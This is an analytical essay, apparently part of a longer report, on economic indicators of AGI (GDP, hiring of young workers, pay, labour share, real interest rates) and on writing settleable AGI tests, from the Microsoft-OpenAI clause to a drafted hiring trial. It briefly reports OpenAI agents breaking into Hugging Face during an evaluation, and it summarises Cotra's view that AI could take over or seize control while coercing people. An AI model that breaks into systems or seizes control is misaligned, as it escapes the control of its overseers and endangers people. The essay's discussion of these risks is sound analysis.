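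Much of that equipment comes from abroad. If a company installs servers worth $100 million, of which $80 million are imports, the accounts add $100 million under investment and subtract $80 million under imports. GDP rises by $20 million, the part made at home. The economist Menzie Chinn finds in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that in the third quarter investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. His figures leave out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is harder to import.

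Final sales to private domestic purchasers, a popular measure of underlying demand, grew even faster, at 5.8%. This measure includes spending on imported servers without subtracting the imports, so it is a particularly poor guide to AI's contribution.

Hopes about AI can also raise GDP through share prices, whether or not they come true. Khaleej Times reports that richer households, whose wealth had grown with the stock market, did most to drive consumer spending. Part of that wealth came from hopes about AI, and it has since shrunk in a sell-off. Forecasts cited in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) put fourth-quarter growth at 2.9%.

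To measure AI's output, statisticians would have to separate it from other output. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is also affiliated with the Anthropic Institute, described such an attempt in a keynote at the Bank of England in June 2026. He and Patrick McKelvey treat all AI-related activity as a separate "AI economy" and measure its production.

This approach gives early warning. Suppose the AI economy is 1% of the total and doubles every year, while everything else stands still. Total growth would be 1.0% in the first year, then 2.0%, 3.9%, 7.5% and 13.9%. It would meet Nadella's criterion only in the fifth year, but a separate account of the AI economy would show the doubling from the first. Investor enthusiasm can also make a sector double for a while, so a separate account improves the timing of the evidence more than its reliability.

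### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment records can show effects too small to see in GDP. The best-known study is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

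The 19% shortfall is relative to employment in other jobs. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 11% elsewhere, the gap would be 19%. The group is also small. If it made up 2% of all workers, the shortfall would amount to about 0.4% of total employment, too little to stand out in national figures.

Critics mainly object to the timing. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Young programmers' employment peaked around the end of that year, when ChatGPT had been out for only a few weeks and could hardly have replaced them. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment had not risen more among exposed workers than among others. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole. Both used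 a household survey that includes few young workers in any one occupation, so they could easily have missed an effect confined to that group.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to remove the effects of the business cycle by comparing workers in the same firm at the same time. If expensive credit makes a bank cut all hiring, its hiring of young programmers and young security guards should fall by a similar proportion, and the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups. This works less well if expensive credit makes the bank cancel software projects in particular.

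The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI, because jobs done entirely on a computer are suited to language models as well as to working from home or hiring cheaper workers abroad. Employers may also avoid hiring beginners into remote teams, where they learn less from colleagues. The gap remained when the Stanford researchers excluded occupations that people can do from home, and also when they excluded technology firms. These checks make it more likely that AI is responsible for part of the gap. They don't show whether AI is doing the work that new hires would have done, since managers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to be able to do that work soon.

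The wider labour market shows little sign of displacement. In September 2026 American employers had 7.5 million vacancies, hired 5.4 million people and laid off 1.6 million, according to The Tribune, and by late November new claims for unemployment benefit were at a 57-year low. Low layoffs and few benefit claims are good evidence against mass replacement but poor evidence about beginners, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates lays nobody off, and graduates who have never worked usually can't claim benefits.

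Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would still count against the strongest claims about AGI. Experienced staff cost more, so an employer with a capable AI accountant would want to replace them too. The pattern fits a system that does a beginner's tasks and needs an experienced person to direct it.

### Pay in exposed occupations

Pay has changed less than hiring. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found little difference in pay trends between exposed and unexposed occupations. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of chatbot use in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of earnings and hours, and found no significant effect on either up to 2024. These results are early, and Danish pay agreements may slow any change, but the records cover workers' actual earnings. So far the evidence goes against Imas's prediction that AI will affect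 wages before employment.

Average pay in an occupation can rise because there are fewer juniors. A firm with 20 juniors on $50,000 and 80 seniors on $100,000 has average pay of $90,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave until only 10 remain, the average rises to about $94,400, although nobody's pay has increased. Analysts therefore need to follow the same people over time and look separately at what new recruits are offered.

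In Restrepo's model, pay can stay steady even as AGI arrives. If computing power is scarce, firms automate work gradually and total wages keep rising, though pay dips temporarily for some groups. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, firms automate each task as soon as they can, and pay moves in sudden jumps. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a premium, which disappears when AI learns the last of those tasks. A sudden fall in one profession's pay would therefore be a stronger sign of AI than a slow change in everyone's, but the absence of any fall would not show that AI cannot do the work.

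### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Restrepo's model predicts a fall, so the record low may look like evidence of AGI.

Data revisions and the treatment of self-employment weaken this evidence. In September the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter. The later figure of 53.0% can be a record low only if the 52.8% has since been revised upwards, and that revision would be as large as many of the changes an analyst might want to explain. The bureau also has to estimate what the self-employed earn for their labour, which it does by assuming they get the same hourly pay as employees.

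The other weakness is inflation, because labour's share falls whenever prices rise faster than labour costs per unit of output. In the year to the second quarter, business prices rose by 4.7% and labour costs per unit by 1.4%, which by itself lowers the share by about 3%, or well over one percentage point. Tariffs, higher energy costs during the war with Iran and strong demand were pushing prices up, and pay usually lags behind prices. The share had also been falling since about 2000, long before language models. A much lower share after inflation has settled would be better evidence.

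### The interest-rate test

Investors have a reason to anticipate AGI, and their expectations should affect interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out this test in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which grew out of an essay of January 2023. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect a catastrophe to kill them. Either way they save less and borrow more, and lenders can charge more. The real interest rate (the rate after inflation) should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. In its simplest form:

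real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, there is no risk of extinction, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors were certain of 10% growth, they would demand 11%. The three economists also present evidence that long-term real rates have been higher in countries where forecasters expected faster growth. They concluded in 2023 that markets were not expecting transformative AI within the next few decades.

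The relevant figure is the yield on long-term bonds whose payments rise with inflation. For ten-year US bonds of this type, it was roughly 2% for most of 2025. Short-term rates get more news coverage but are a poor guide to the distant future. In late November 2026 the Federal Reserve's main rate was between 3.75% and 4.00%, and consumer prices had risen by 3.8% over the year to October, as Khaleej Times reports. The short-term real rate was therefore close to zero. Investors expected rate increases in December and January because inflation was too high, which has little to do with AGI.

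Real rates of about 2% are hard to reconcile with a general belief that growth will soon reach 10%, but they are compatible with investors seeing it as a serious possibility. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that growth averages 10% over the next thirty years and a 90% chance that it stays at 2%. With the same formula applied to each future, the thirty-year rate rises only from 3.0% to 3.3%, because lenders care most about repayment in the futures where they are poor. If the chance of fast growth is 50%, the rate is about 5.0%. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years adds less than half a percentage point.

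AI can also push interest rates both up and down. Korinek notes that investment in AI raises rates by increasing the demand for funds, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and lower them. A rise in rates could mislead an observer, because technology companies have borrowed huge sums for data centres, which would push rates up even if the investment turned out to be a mistake. Extra saving could hide real progress, because workers who expected AGI would have a strong reason to save if most of the gains went to the owners of machines, as in Restrepo's model.

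Defenders of the test reply that anyone who knows better than the market can profit by betting on higher rates. But such a bet can lose money for years before it pays, and a trader who correctly predicts a catastrophe gains nothing from it. Most importantly, interest rates reflect what investors believe, and investors may know little about AI. An assessor can learn nothing from a low rate about an ability that investors have overlooked.

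### Which indicators would move first

Korinek expects money, chips and talent to flow into AI early in an economic take-off. Progress in other sciences, a fall in the value of mental work and rapid growth would come later. The table lists the indicators discussed here in the order they are likely to move. This order is a judgement, and the middle places could easily change.

| Indicator | When AGI would probably move it | How easily something else moves it |
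|---|---|---|
| Long-term real interest rates | Before AGI, if investors expect it | Very easily: inflation policy, government debt, borrowing for data centres |
| Investment in AI | Before AGI | Very easily: optimism and cheap credit |
| Hiring of beginners in exposed jobs | Within months | Easily: interest rates, earlier overhiring, offshoring |
| Pay of experienced workers in exposed jobs | Within months or a few years | Less easily: offshoring, pay agreements |
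| Productivity over several years | After years | Fairly easily: recessions, investment, revisions |
| Labour's share of income | After years | Easily: inflation, market power, revisions |
| Growth of 10% a year in rich countries | Last, and perhaps never | Hardly at all, if it lasts |

Many things other than AGI can usually move an early indicator. The pay of experienced workers is a partial exception and deserves more attention than it gets. It could change long before growth does, and a recession seldom cuts pay in one profession without also cutting it in similar ones.

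A fall in wages is more informative when read together with output. If experienced accountants' pay falls because clients have less money, they should also be auditing fewer companies. If their pay falls while the number of audits rises and the quality holds, somebody has found a cheaper way to do the work. That might be AI or accountants abroad, and records of where the hours were worked could show which. If the same pattern appeared in translation, law and software, in countries at different points of the business cycle, it would be very hard to blame on interest rates.

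## Writing a test of AGI that can be settled

None of these indicators includes a rule for deciding when AGI has arrived. People who sign a contract or make a bet that depends on AGI need one, because one side will owe the other money when the condition is met. The rule has to be clear enough that people who disagree about AI can agree on whether a system meets it.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

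When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Under the resulting clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause through seven years of announcements. The clause's only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter.

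The companies reportedly added a profit threshold in 2023. According to documents described by The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems would also have to outperform people at most valuable work, as in the charter.

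The words "ability to generate" make the test a matter of opinion, although a sum of money looks easy to check. OpenAI did not then expect an annual profit until 2029, so for years its accounts could not have shown whether the test had been met. A judge would have had to forecast what the systems could earn, which depends on competition as well as ability, as in Suleyman's retail test.

The clause also let an interested party decide whether AGI had been reached. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would do so too early. That month OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. But its exclusive rights would last only until AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with it only until the panel confirmed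 AGI. The panel's verdict could also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030.

A panel removes the conflict of interest but leaves the definition vague. The announcement named neither the experts nor the standard they would apply, and a joint statement in February 2026 said only that the contractual definition had not changed. Experts could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about what "most" work means.

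Two months later the companies abandoned the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". The payments are 20% of OpenAI's product revenue, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks* cites a report that the cap is $38 billion.

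If the October 2025 terms had still applied when OpenAI released Astra, payments of about $10 billion a year, as implied by OpenAI's annual revenue of roughly $50 billion, would have depended heavily on Brockman's opinion. A formal declaration and a favourable panel would have ended those payments.

### The rules of three forecasting questions

Forecasters face the same problem, with less money involved. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs two long-standing questions on when general AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute puts a third question to a panel of experts. The table gives the most recent median forecast found for each question, from October 2026 for Metaculus and June 2026 for the institute.

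| Question | What the system must do | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour Turing test, build a model car, and score highly on knowledge and programming | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
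| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* gives the original rules of the weaker question. The system must do well enough in conversation to win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and score 90% on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

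The rules require one unified system to do all this. The business professor Ethan Mollick claims that only the Atari game remains, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), but he credits three different models with the other tests, GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the language test and GPT-4 with the exam. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the SAT papers in those models' training data. The game may remain unplayed only because no developer would gain customers by having a general model explore all 24 rooms.

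Some clauses could fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A commercial assistant might fail the Turing test because its developer trained it to admit that it is an AI. Relying on an outside contest is also risky. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "ambiguous". The rules also accept a "confident credible statement" by the developers in place of a demonstration, so a company could settle the question in its own favour unless somebody contested it. Disputed cases go to the question's author and two experts he chooses.

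The stronger question has a harder conversation test, in which judges try to expose the machine and can send it pictures and sound. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* reproduces an earlier wording of the stronger question's rules. The system must also control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, average 90% on a large set of knowledge questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. If flawed tests were as common as in SWE-bench Verified, a system that solved every programming problem correctly might score only about 84%, below the required 90%.

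80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that these rules are both too strict and too loose. A system could fail the model car test and still be able to do remote office work or scientific research. None of the tests requires a long project, so a system could also pass them all without being able to carry one out.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI in terms much closer to real work. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The baseline is how professionals performed in 2025, so the standard can't rise as people learn to use AI. A system that its developer kept in the laboratory wouldn't count, because it wouldn't be commercially available. A majority of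 the institute's panel must also agree that AGI exists, so the question is partly a forecast of the panel's opinion.

### How much of the gap comes from the rules

The two Metaculus medians are three years and two months apart. Each question has roughly 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on the same site, so most of that gap probably comes from the rules for resolving each question.

The gap between the two forecasts was wider a year earlier. In October 2025 the listing for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed 17 October 2027 for the weaker question and June 2033 for the stronger one. In the same month, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) had a median of 10 May 2029. The harder conversation test accounted for about 19 months of the gap, and the other requirements for about four years. The robot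 requirement is the most likely cause of most of those four years, though only 175 people had forecast the Turing test, and they may differ from the people who forecast the other two questions.

Over the following year, the median date for the stronger question moved more than two and a half years closer, while the date for the weaker one moved by only six weeks. Progress in AI can hardly explain why the easier test's date barely moved, so that date may now depend less on what AI can do than on whether anyone runs the demonstration. By late October 2026, forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 23 September, which had already passed. This could be sensible, because the question uses the date when a system was first publicly described, and judges may accept that system only later. Some forecasters may also have left old predictions in place.

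The gap of almost 20 years between the stronger Metaculus question and the institute's is harder to explain, because the institute's question has much stricter rules and was answered by different people. The institute's experts put a 20% chance on the panel not agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. If that possibility counts as "later", their median moves from 2050 to about 2057, by interpolation between the published dates. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) considered the same definition as Metaculus and gave it only a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. They answered before ChatGPT appeared, and people who forecast AI on Metaculus tend to be unusually interested in it. The institute could separate the effect of the rules from that of the forecasters by asking its own panel to forecast the Metaculus questions.

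### AI that could keep itself running

A criterion can also deliberately depend on deployment. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra proposed one such criterion, a "completely self-sufficient AI population", in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. It would be met if, after everyone on Earth suddenly died, the AI systems could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely, starting with the chips, power stations and robots already in place. They would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips from it and eventually find substitutes for whatever ran out.

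A system with all the necessary skills could still fail the test. If people still maintained the power stations, for example, there might be too few robots to take over before the electricity went off. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and the criterion makes that disagreement clear. Cotra thinks an AI population that meets the criterion might exist within five years and probably will within ten. She suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd.

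The objection is that a single date mixes two disagreements. Someone who answers 2060 may doubt that AI will have the skills any sooner, or may expect governments to keep people in charge of power stations even after AI could run them. Forecasters could avoid this by giving one date for when AI will be able to run everything and another for when it will actually do so.

Nobody can run the full experiment, so judges would have to infer the answer from smaller trials, such as a chip factory that operates for a year with no people inside. Cotra expects a period in which a few people still work and nobody knows how replaceable they are. As a test of AGI, the criterion would also produce a false negative for a system that did all the world's office work but relied on human miners.

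Cotra chose self-sufficiency because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI that killed everyone before it could maintain itself would shut down too. But she warns that AI might seize control while people still did the physical work, perhaps under coercion, so people should take precautions before AI becomes self-sufficient.

### Matching the test to the decision

How much evidence someone should demand before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose delaying a launch by two months costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the system turned out to be dangerous. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Suppose also that a retraining programme costs $10 billion and would save $12 billion if AI displaced many workers. The programme is worthwhile only if the chance of displacement exceeds about 83%. With these invented figures,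 a government could reasonably delay the launch on weak evidence but wait for strong evidence before funding the retraining.

Economic policy can usually wait for deployment data. A parliament could pass a law now that automatically extends unemployment benefits if employment or pay in occupations exposed to AI falls by a set amount, whether or not AGI caused the fall. The 10% growth criterion would be met far too late even for this purpose.

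Safety decisions can't wait for such data, because a system can do harm before anyone sells it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, with no customer involved. METR's *AGI*, a 2025 primer, defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. It also warns that systems short of AGI could, to a lesser degree, help with biological weapons and lead to cyberattacks and loss of human control. A safety rule that took effect only once a system met the definition would miss those risks. Regulators would do better to test for each dangerous ability before release and leave the word AGI out of the rule.

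One definition cannot easily serve both purposes, as the Future Fund found in 2022. The fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for essays that would change its views on AI. It counted AGI as developed if AI changed the world as profoundly as cheap machines that could replace all human labour would. Extinction would not appear as economic growth, so the fund added that AI would count automatically if it caused extinction or drastically limited humanity's future.

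Although the addition removed a false negative, it also created a false positive. One reader asked about a case in which a person uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity. The definition seemed to count that AI as AGI, even though a narrow tool could be enough to design the virus. The fund replied that it would not count this case and conceded that the wording was imperfect. It would probably count an AI that planned the attack and released the virus without human direction, even if that AI could not yet do all human work.

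That answer makes sense as a definition of AGI. The distinction matters much less to a safety regulator, because the virus would be just as deadly either way. Separate questions on whether AI could replace human labour and whether it could cause a catastrophe would have served the fund better. A bet on extinction also can't be settled if extinction happens, because nobody would be left to settle it.

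### A question drafted in full

The question below is for someone who has to judge a company's claim of AGI, using a definition based on ability and limited to computer work. It uses the hiring trial as its method and adds the rules needed to reach a verdict.

> By 31 December 2029, will one AI system have passed a three-month trial in at least 115 of 200 computer-based jobs, drawn at random from those that existed in the United States in 2025?

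| Clause | Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System | One version of a model in one harness, fixed before the draw. It may take notes and learn on the job. It need not be on sale. | False positive: a collection of programs, each built for one job. False negative: a capable system that its developer or the law keeps off the market. |
| Sample | The organisers draw the jobs from official employment figures and give every job an equal chance. The developer learns the result only when the trials begin. | False positive: a system tuned to jobs that its developer chose. |
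| Pass in one job | The employer pays for three more months of the work before learning whether a person or an AI did it. | False positive: polite approval of work that nobody would buy. |
| Pass mark | 115 jobs. The result is valid only if employers also renew at least 160 of 200 newly hired people in the same jobs. | False positive: a lucky draw. False negative: employers who demand more than they do of people. |
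| Cost | Computing at its full cost, failed attempts, checking and repairs come to at most five times the new hires' pay. | False positive: success that depends on unlimited computing power or a hidden subsidy. |
| Human help | The AI gets the same files and the same amount of colleagues' and managers' time as a new hire. An assistant may sign papers or carry things for it, for up to two hours a week. The developer's staff may not intervene. | False positive: an engineer who does the thinking. False negative: a failure caused by a signature or a parcel. |
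| Redesigned or abolished jobs | The organisers rebuild the job from its 2025 description, and the new hire is someone trained for it. If they can't rebuild more than ten jobs, there is no verdict. | False negative: leaving out jobs that AI has already taken. False positive: crediting AI with every job that has disappeared. |
| Judge | Five auditors with no stake in any AI company, named before the draw, decide by majority whether everyone followed the rules. A developer's statement does not count. | False positive: a developer that judges itself. False negative: a competitor or business partner that blocks the verdict. |
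| Date | The auditors publish "yes", "no" or, if nobody has completed a valid trial, "untested". | False negative: treating the lack of a test as a lack of ability. |

The pass mark is 115 rather than 100 to make passing by luck unlikely. A system that could pass in exactly half of all such jobs would reach 115 in a sample of 200 only about 2% of the time. One that could pass in 65% of them would miss the mark about 1% of the time, and one that could pass in 60% would miss it about a fifth of the time. Anyone who thinks "most" should mean 90% can raise the mark. But requiring all 200 would be a mistake, because if employers wrongly rejected good work in 1% of jobs, a perfect system would pass every job only 13% of the time.

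A score of 115 could still come from a system that does some jobs reliably and others not at all, or from one that is erratic in all of them. If the organisers repeated the trial in the same jobs, the first system would pass mostly the same ones again, while the second would pass a different set. Publishing the results by occupation would also help distinguish them.

The rule for abolished jobs matters more the later the test takes place. Suppose AI has already taken over 60 of the 200 jobs and passes in 70 of the remaining 140. If the organisers dropped the 60, the system would score 50% and fail. If they rebuilt those jobs and it passed in all of them, it would score 130 out of 200, or 65%, and pass. But a company may also have closed a department because its product stopped selling, so the organisers can't assume that AI would have passed in every abolished job.

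The cost limit follows the Forecasting Research Institute. It allows for a system that is still too expensive for most employers but might soon be affordable. If its price halved every year, a system that cost five times as much as a person would cost the same as the person in a little over two years. The auditors should publish the actual ratio, because an employer deciding this year needs that figure more than the verdict.

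A single date also loses information. *Annual AGI Benchmarking Event*, an earlier proposal, recommended one-year forecasting questions, tasks that nobody knows beforehand and a measure of how general a system is instead of a yes or no. The organisers could follow it by drawing 200 new jobs every year and reporting the number passed. A rise from 40 jobs to 80 would be important even though both results would count as a "no".

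The trial would cost little compared with the sums that depend on such claims. Three months' pay for 200 new hires at an average salary of $60,000 comes to $3 million, and the AI could cost up to $15 million more. Organising the trial and compensating employers for bad work would add to that. It may be harder to recruit 200 willing employers than to fund the trial.

A developer could not use this trial as its safety check. The trial would give a possibly unreleased system access to the files and accounts of up to 200 employers, so someone would have to test the system for dangerous abilities before it started work.
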